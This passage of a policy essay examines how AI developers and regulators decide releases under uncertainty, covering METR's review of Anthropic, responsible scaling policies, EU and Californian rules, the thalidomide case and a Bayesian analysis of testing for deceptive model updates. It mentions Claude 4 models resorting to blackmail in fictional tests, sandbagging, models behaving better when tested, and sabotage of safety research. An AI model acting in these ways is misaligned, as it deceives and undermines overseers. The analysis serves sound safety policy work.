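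METR's independence matters more for the overall verdict. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

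The objection about authority is hard to answer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR therefore depended on the consent of the company it was reviewing. The charge of bias is harder to judge. METR said it would probably have rejected one conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and called the evidence for another far from adequate. Reviewers who were simply protecting friends would be unlikely to write that. Social ties could still affect the final best guess, which rests on judgement outsiders cannot check.

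If companies can veto the publication of reviews, the published ones can be more favorable than the full set, even when every reviewer is impartial. If 20 of every 100 reviews were damning and companies blocked half of those, the public would see 10 damning reviews among 90, or 11% instead of 20%. The October review shows that Anthropic allowed severe criticism to be published at least once, but readers cannot tell from published reviews how often a company blocks one.

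Anthropic has since changed the terms. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, and that it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. This removes the selection problem for that work and makes it easier for METR to find what Anthropic has overlooked. It does not answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic could withdraw the access.

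Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, has called for publishing evidence over verifying companies' claims. A reviewer who verifies a claim starts from what the company chose to assert, and the public has to trust the reviewer's verdict. Published evidence lets people with no ties to the company or the reviewer reach their own conclusions, including about risks the company never mentioned. METR moved partway toward this approach with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it gathered evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

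Anthropic redacts text that might help people misuse its models or that would reveal commercially sensitive information, and some transcripts would do both. But the October review shows the drawback of withholding evidence, because the public could not see the examples that changed the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic could probably have published the anonymised answers of its 16 employees, which are easier to release, and left the missing one blank.

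## Claude Opus 4 and the rules on who must prove what

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. A company also needs a rule for releases where nobody can make that argument. Anthropic applied such a rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them.

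### Ruling out danger

The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. The version in force in May 2025 set a threshold for how much a model could help with weapons. Models well below the threshold needed only baseline protections, called ASL-2, while models above it needed the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic also had to use ASL-3 if it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold.

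The evidence about Opus 4 was suggestive, but it did not show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had improved less and did not come near the threshold.

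Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold. A company that waits for proof of danger might add extra safeguards only if p is above 95%, while a company that has to rule danger out might add them unless p is below 5%. The burden of proof therefore affects the decision only when p is between 5% and 95%. If nobody tests the model, p stays at the prior, so a model with a prior of 20% would get extra safeguards only under the second rule.

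These cut-offs are invented, and Anthropic did not define "rule out" with a number. But since October 2024 its staff had needed to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, so an unsupported guess that p was 2% would not have been enough. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous, and they could not.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 despite its doubts. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model whether or not the tests showed they were required. A developer that starts building safeguards only after an ambiguous result has to choose between a long delay and releasing the model without them.

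### What the precaution cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, models that scan users' requests and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to add a "moderate" amount of computing. It also expected them to block some legitimate requests, so it let vetted users apply for exemptions. The company paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and put more than 100 security controls in place to prevent theft of the model's weights.

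Anthropic published no total cost for the safeguards, but later wrote that it had introduced them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" (Anthropic, 2026). Their benefit is harder to estimate. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the safeguards prevented little harm, though they gave the company practice for later models. They also had a serious gap, since the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year. The "cannot rule out" standard determined which safeguards Anthropic had to apply, but someone still had to check that they worked.

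### A capability threshold and a disposition problem

ASL-3 covered misuse for weapons and theft of the weights. Opus 4 also had a known behavioral problem, since the Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Anthropic studied and disclosed this, but its policy had no threshold for blackmail or deception, so uncertainty about whether the model would do either did not trigger any safeguard.

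There were practical reasons for the difference. Biosecurity experts could describe the steps to a weapon and say which ones a novice would fail at, which gave Anthropic something to test. A classifier can block weapons instructions whatever the model's motives are, whereas a filter for deception would have to recognise false statements that look like true ones. Anthropic could also remove the weapons safeguards later if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

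The policy addressed dispositions indirectly. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to produce an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

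### The policy after February 2026

Anthropic's old policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if it could not provide such safeguards. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally, but it does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against help with known chemical and biological weapons.

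Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will wait until its precautions match theirs.

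Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In 2025 it added safeguards because it lacked evidence about the model, but under the new commitments it is free to proceed when it lacks evidence about competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a statement of intent, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

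Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company's pause might not make the world safer, because careless developers would set the pace if only careful ones stopped. Anthropic also describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic could act on this doubt by itself, but found it a weak basis for persuading other companies and governments.

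In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they are fairly positive about the new policy overall. The old promise had an escape clause for when competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of the risk to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, though they point out that the company still largely assesses itself.

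Others were harsher, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among his reasons for doubting the company, because it dropped the promise to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance of safety. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively.

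Flexibility is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, because tests go out of date quickly. But Anthropic had already done that in 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with the affirmative case. In 2026 it changed what happens when the case fails. The collective-action argument is a better defence of that change, but it concerns what a delay would achieve, not whether the model is safe. Anthropic's new policy separates these two questions on paper by requiring its risk reports to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the company thinks it adds little to the risk from other developers.

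The new policy also covers dispositions more directly. In a category on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage, which could include evidence that they do not tend to deceive. Anthropic itself promises to describe its models' capabilities and dispositions, its monitoring and the resulting level of risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

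### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers, not just Anthropic, added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

OpenAI did so again in August 2026, this time over hacking. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for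 proof, it would have used a model with critical hacking abilities under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

This precaution was more burdensome than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Part of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's doubt about Astra does not explain all of the delays and extra computing.

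OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to measure a few "tracked" capabilities for each major release. OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a model at the "High" level, and must halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But a risk can be tracked only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards were therefore only "research categories", which OpenAI studied without setting thresholds.

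The measurability criterion has a sensible purpose, because a threshold that nobody can measure is useless. But it also excludes a risk from the strictest rules because that risk is hard to measure, which is the mistake Yankelovich warned about. OpenAI softened this in one respect by allowing itself to use a conservative upper bound on a model's abilities, instead of its test score, if the model appears to be sandbagging. Missing information then counts against release. OpenAI has since added checks on dispositions too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, includes alignment tests among the safeguards for internal deployment.

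Google DeepMind likewise applies its "tracked" level when it cannot rule out a capability, and must then reduce any remaining risk it finds unacceptable. At higher levels, the company reviews a safety case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that since September 2025 this has applied to large internal rollouts as well as public releases. Google DeepMind (2025) promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but its own staff make them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the current version of the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

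These frameworks do little about risks that nobody has listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic's framework before its 2026 rewrite. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, so outsiders could not tell what would happen if a test was missing.

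### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring proof of safety. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, considering the model's dispositions as well as its capabilities. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

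A signatory that has not assessed one of the four risks therefore cannot release its model without breaking the code. But the developer judges the risks itself. It must send a report to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't need the office's approval before release. The European Commission can later demand changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

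California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents. The law sets no level of risk that would bar a release. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

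A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic has put its legal commitments in a separate document, which Calvin criticised for containing no binding commitments on how the company uses models internally. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the Californian and European rules, and it says that its main framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Separating legal commitments from voluntary ones lets a company set itself a higher standard without legal risk, but also abandon that standard without a penalty.

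The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. Neither deadline requires a model to pass a test before release.

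| Rule | If nobody has tested a listed risk | If nobody has tested an unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | Release allowed only with stricter safeguards | Allowed |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Allowed with disclosure and existing safeguards; delayed in two situations that depend on competitors | Allowed |
| OpenAI's framework | Delayed until OpenAI measures the capability | Allowed |
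| Google DeepMind's framework | Allowed once DeepMind judges the remaining risk acceptable | Allowed |
| EU Code of Practice | Delayed until the developer assesses the risk and judges it acceptable | Allowed, unless the developer's own search identifies the risk as systemic |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed, unless the developer's framework promised a test | Allowed |
| White House accord | Allowed | Allowed |

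The flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update would probably have belonged in the last column under all of these rules. The EU's harmful manipulation category might cover an extreme case, but a developer could reasonably have decided that excessive praise did not qualify.

### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

American drug law has used both defaults. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The law had not required its maker to test it for safety. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, which it could extend to 180.

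In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. Each time she declared the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it and the review period restarted. The company complained repeatedly to her superiors.

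In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, though she had no evidence that it harmed unborn children. That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its German manufacturer withdrew it. Thalidomide injured an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide.

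The law let Kelsey pause the 60-day review without proving that the drug was dangerous, as long as she could show that the company had not answered a reasonable question. The testers at OpenAI who thought the April 2025 update felt off had no such power. But Kelsey's success also depended on her persistence, since a busier or more compliant reviewer could have let the 60 days run out.

The law also let a manufacturer give doctors an unapproved drug for "investigation", a gap that resembles the use of unreleased AI models inside companies. Merrell distributed about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way to some 20,000 patients. The FDA later identified 17 affected births in the United States, some involving tablets from abroad.

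In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which bar companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approves it. Previously, they could sell one if the FDA did not object. Companies must also show through controlled studies that a drug works, and the FDA gained more control over the experimental use of drugs. The effectiveness requirement went beyond the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

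### The drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the new rules in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 40 drugs with new active ingredients reached the American market each year in the decade before the amendments, compared with about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman modelled how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He found that the value of the missing drugs far exceeded the savings from keeping ineffective ones off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was comparable to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

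Critics doubted both the number of drugs lost to the law and their value. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules, and found that drug research had become less productive there too, though the fall was smaller. Regulation therefore probably explains only part of the American decline. In a better-known objection, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) disputed Peltzman's method of valuing drugs.

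Peltzman inferred a drug's value largely from how much of it people bought once doctors had experience with it. Sales are a poor measure of that value if doctors cannot easily tell whether a drug works, which is the problem controlled studies are meant to solve.

The FDA later re-examined drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, or 31%, not effective. If the same share of new active ingredients was ineffective, about 12 of the 40 introduced each year were no loss, and they would account for half of the drop of 24 a year. The comparison is crude because many of the 3,443 products were combinations of older ingredients.

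Even if Peltzman's figure is too high, he identified a loss that a regulator can easily miss. Reporters could photograph the children whom thalidomide had injured, but nobody could identify the patients whom a missing drug would have helped. Counting something as zero because it is unmeasured is a mistake, whether a company does it with a risk or a regulator does it with a benefit.

Drug approval is a poor template for AI for several reasons. A drug stays the same during years of trials, whereas developers replace their models within months. Chatbots also have no equivalent of a drug's stated use and defined group of patients, because people use them for almost anything. And a model, unlike a drug, can recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Requiring approval for every model update could therefore cause long delays and still produce weak evidence. Pausing the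 review clock would be easier to transfer to AI. A reviewer with a specific, answerable question could hold up a release until the developer answered it.

### The dispute over evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding evidence can be a delaying tactic. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil fuel companies did the same about climate change. Casper et al. also argue that the available evidence about AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study familiar and easily measured harms more than new or diffuse ones. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to overlook the harms that are hardest to measure.

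They propose regulation that produces evidence. Governments could require developers to register models, document their risk assessments, give independent assessors access and report incidents. These rules do not assume that a model is dangerous, so a lack of proof of danger is not a good objection to them.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, defend the principle that Casper and colleagues are wary of, but recommend similar measures. They want policy to rest on credible evidence and also to generate more of it, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. The two groups still disagree about how much governments should restrict AI before the new evidence arrives.

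Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no particular policy. Its writing group included Casper, Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor.

One kind of mistake can be harder to correct than the other. Anthropic could switch off its classifiers if Opus 4 proved harmless, but nobody could recall weapons instructions a user had already obtained. Cheap, reversible safeguards therefore require less evidence than a ban. A duty to collect evidence requires even less, provided that a worthless test would not satisfy it.

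That proviso matters because the burden of proof affects which tests developers run. If developers may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, a sensitive test can only count against release, so they have a reason not to run one. If they have to show that the model is safe, they need clean results, which they can get most easily from weak tests. A rule that requires proof of safety must therefore also require proof that the tests would have detected the danger.

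In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on the release decision. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could include faster repair of software flaws or better surveillance for disease outbreaks. These measures would help regardless of which company released a dangerous model, even after its weights had become public.

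Resilience works best against harms that people notice quickly. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and Lenz raised the alarm only four years later, although the injuries were visible at birth. A chatbot that slowly isolates its users would leave less obvious signs. Outside institutions would also struggle to notice a model that sabotages safety research inside the company that built it, so protection against that risk depends much more on what the company must show before its own staff start using the model.

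## A release decision worked through with a prior for unmeasured change

Under most of the rules in the last section, a developer may release a model without testing for a change in disposition that nobody has listed. But the right decision depends on how likely such a change is, and leaving the risk out of the comparison leads to the same choice as setting its probability to zero. With even a rough estimate of that probability, a company can work out when to delay a release, how much to spend on a test, and when to release the model without one.

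### Zero as a prior

A prior of zero is extreme because no evidence can change it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Suppose a company runs the strong test from the first section, which flags 95% of deceptive updates and 5% of honest ones. If the runs are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of deception by 95/5, or 19.

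| Prior probability of deception | After one flag | After three flags | After five flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.7% | 71% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the ban on such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) describes a version of the rule that allows a probability of 1 only for a claim that follows logically from what a person already knows. By the same reasoning, only a logical impossibility should have a probability of 0. Lindley advised leaving a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise a person will "never be influenced by any data", a remark quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*.

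Managers who leave out a risk rarely believe that it is impossible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, so evidence did change minds once staff saw it. Assigning a risk zero probability does harm earlier, when a company decides whether to test for it. Someone with a prior of zero expects any alarm from a test for deception to be false, and so has no reason to run the test.

### Releasing or holding the update

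*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes a standard way to choose between launching a change and rolling it back. The decision-maker lists the possible actions, uses the data to assign probabilities to the change's possible effects, sets a loss for each combination of action and effect, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

The same method works for the chatbot update in the first section. Suppose that releasing it brings a benefit of 1, that a harmful dispositional change would cost 50, and that holding it back is worth 0. These values are invented, and the unit is whatever the release is worth to everyone it affects. If p is the probability of a harmful change, then

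expected value of release = 1 − 50p.

This is positive only if p is below 1/50, or 2%. The first section gives the value of p for each kind of evidence, starting from a 5% prior.

| Evidence | Probability of harmful change | Expected loss | Expected value of release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 2.5 | −1.5 | Hold |
| Clean result, weak test | 3.7% | 1.87 | −0.87 | Hold |
| Clean result, strong test | 0.28% | 0.14 | +0.86 | Release |
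| No test, risk scored as zero | 0% | 0 | +1 | Release |

A company that scores the risk as zero releases every update. Over 100 updates like this one, it would on average gain 100 and lose 250. If it held back all 100, it would gain and lose nothing. If it ran the strong test on each and released those that passed, it would release about 90, for an average net gain of 78.

The calculation counts harm to everyone, but a company may count only the harm it bears itself. If it received the whole benefit but bore only a fifth of the harm, it would compare a benefit of 1 with a harm of 10p and release the untested update, leaving everyone combined 1.5 worse off. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches the same conclusion with an economic model in which society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous. In the model, firms that bear only part of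 the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much it improves the decisions people make with it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this idea to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, which Lindley and Morris DeGroot later extended.

With the strong test, 90.25% of all updates are honest and pass (95% of 95%), and 0.25% are deceptive and pass (5% of 5%). The company releases both groups, 90.5% of the total, and holds the rest. The expected value of this plan is

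0.905 × 1 − 0.0025 × 50 = 0.78.

Without the test, the company would hold the update and get 0. It should therefore run the test if the expense and any losses from delay total no more than 0.78. A perfect test would be worth 0.95, so the strong test provides most of the possible gain.

The weak test is worth nothing here because the company would hold the update whatever the result. Releasing the updates that pass would have an expected value of 0.9375 − 0.035 × 50, or −0.81. A clean result is still evidence, since it lowers the risk from 5% to 3.7%. Four independent clean results from weak tests would lower the risk to 1.5%, low enough for release, and a plan to run all four would be worth 0.19 before costs. Tests that share scenarios would be worth less.

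Kaur gives a formula for how strong the evidence must be. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O₀ the prior odds that the model is unsafe. With sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, a clean result justifies release if

(1 − s) / (1 − f) ≤ 1 / (L · O₀).

In the example, L is 49, because a harmful release causes a loss of 50 but still brings the benefit of 1. The prior odds are 5 to 95, so the right-hand side is about 0.39. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 63%.

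The same formula gives the number of prompts a simple benchmark needs. Suppose a harmful update would misbehave on 1% of prompts and a sound update on 0.5%. About 190 independent prompts without a failure would then justify release. A sound update would have only a 39% chance of passing all 190, so this plan would hold back many sound updates. If both rates were ten times lower, the company would need about 1,900 prompts.

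A test is worth more if engineers can repair what it finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation has value "only through a repair that depends on it". In the five-month record it analyses, findings arrived every fortnight, but the company changed the system in use only three times. The record could look the same if the company bundled several repairs into each change. Before a release, a finding can also be useful without any repair, because the company can keep the old model.

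### Early rollback

So far, a harmful change has cost 50 however the company responds. Suppose instead that it can withdraw the update early, which cuts the loss to 10. Release then pays if p is below 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, so the company should prefer immediate release to holding the update. (A withdrawn update also stops bringing benefits. If it brings only a fifth of them, the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.46.)

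Rollback changes the value of both tests. The strong test is now worth 0.38, because the company could get 0.5 without it. The weak test was worthless before because passing it could not justify a release. It is now worth about 0.09, because a flag from it raises the probability of a harmful change from 5% to 24%, above the new limit of 10%, so the company would hold an update it would otherwise have released.

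All this assumes the company notices the problem. If it notices early enough with probability r, and otherwise suffers the full loss, the average loss from a harmful change is 50 − 40r. At a 5% prior, immediate release is worthwhile only if r is above 75%.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues for early release when harms show only in real use and society can reverse its adoption of AI, because adopting AI quickly is then also a way to find out whether it is harmful. If the update's benefit and harm are spread evenly over a year and a harmful change is certain to come to light after six months, applying Gans's two-period model raises the highest acceptable probability from 2% to 3.9%, which is still below 5%.

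If the company cannot reverse a release, the same model leads to much more caution. Releasing the update to everyone immediately is then best only if the prior is below about 1%. Between 1% and 2%, it is better to release it to only some users (at least half, in this model), because the harm may become apparent before everyone has switched.

Some harms are discovered too late for rollback to help much. Blatant flattery is noticeable within days, but the effects of a chatbot that slowly isolates people might take months to appear, and a developer might never trace them to a particular update. If a model sabotages safety research, people may already have relied on the false results by the time anyone notices. Rollback also cannot recall published weights or weapons instructions that users have saved, and a successor trained on the model's outputs may already have the same fault.

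Institutions can become hard to change too. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after the harm to learning becomes clear. The version a company restores may also be faulty, as OpenAI's was.

### Option value

A company that holds an update can still release it later, but it can't undo a release whose effects are irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry showed that keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities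 with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The mistake is to average before considering what one might learn. Let X be the expected value of release once the evidence is in. A company that waits can release if X is positive and hold if it is negative. In the version of the model set out in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the option value is the average of the best choices minus the best choice on average:

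option value = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X]).

For the update with a loss of 50 if it is harmful, the strong test makes the first term 0.78. The second term is 0 because release is worth −1.5 on average, so holding is better. The option value is 0.78, the same as the value of the test. Fisher shows that the two are equal whenever the company has not already acted. Option value is never negative, but the loss from waiting can be larger.

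It is zero if the company learns nothing while it waits. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes, delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Waiting without a test can help only if evidence arrives from somewhere else. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each month without a disaster makes one less likely, and the odds fall exponentially:

odds after time t = prior odds × e^(−λt).

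Here λ is the rate at which a harm comes to light if it exists, so the average time before it does is 1/λ. The company has to wait about 0.95 times that average to get from 5% to 2%. The wait is less than a week for a harm that typically takes a week to appear, but more than 11 months for one that typically takes a year. By then the company would probably have replaced the model. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans objects to that assumption, and it doesn't suit harms that appear only in long conversations with real users well.

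A limited trial is a third choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns companies adopting AI, points out that they learn something from a pilot that they would not learn by waiting. Releasing the update to 1% of users would carry an expected loss of 0.015, if the harm is proportional to the number of users. A trial would be worth this loss if it detected a harmful change at least 64% of the time and gave false alarms no more than 5% of the time. The paper also cites a warning that a sequence of decisions creates a real option only if the company can stop, its possible losses are limited, and it has a genuine decision to make later. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 was a limited trial, but it could not detect sycophancy.

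A developer can also choose who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI system that helps both hackers and defenders. Defenders get no head start if the system is released to both groups at once or withheld from both. The paper finds that giving it to defenders first is best, after allowing for the downsides of delaying the public release. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview in this way to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. The paper's estimates of AI capability came from a panel of language models, so its general argument is more convincing than the exact length of any head start it calculates. The argument also concerns a known capability, whereas an unknown disposition could harm the defenders themselves.

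Economists later disputed how far Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result extends. It holds when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to release or hold one update. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines choices of degree, such as how much to invest, and concludes that the exceptions to the result are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

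### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% prior is invented, but so is the zero it replaces, and the company has to release or hold the update either way. The company only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 2%, so 4%, 5% and 8% all lead to the same choice.

Lindley regarded every probability as personal, meaning it depends on what a particular person knows, and proposed measuring it by comparison with an urn. A manager could ask whether a harmful change seems more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, two of them red. Anyone who thinks it more likely should not release the update untested. Lindley also observed that people's probabilities normally converge as they share more data. If one employee starts at 1% and another at 20%, a clean result from the strong test brings them to 0.05% and 1.3%, and both should then agree to release.

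A company can also record its priors and check them later. One method, which weather forecasters have used in training, gives each forecast a penalty of (x − E)², where x is the stated probability and E is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that five of 100 updates are harmful. Forecasting 5% for every update gives a total penalty of 4.75, compared with 5 for forecasting zero every time. The difference is so small that a company would need a long record to learn much from it, and it would have to investigate its old updates thoroughly enough to know which were harmful.

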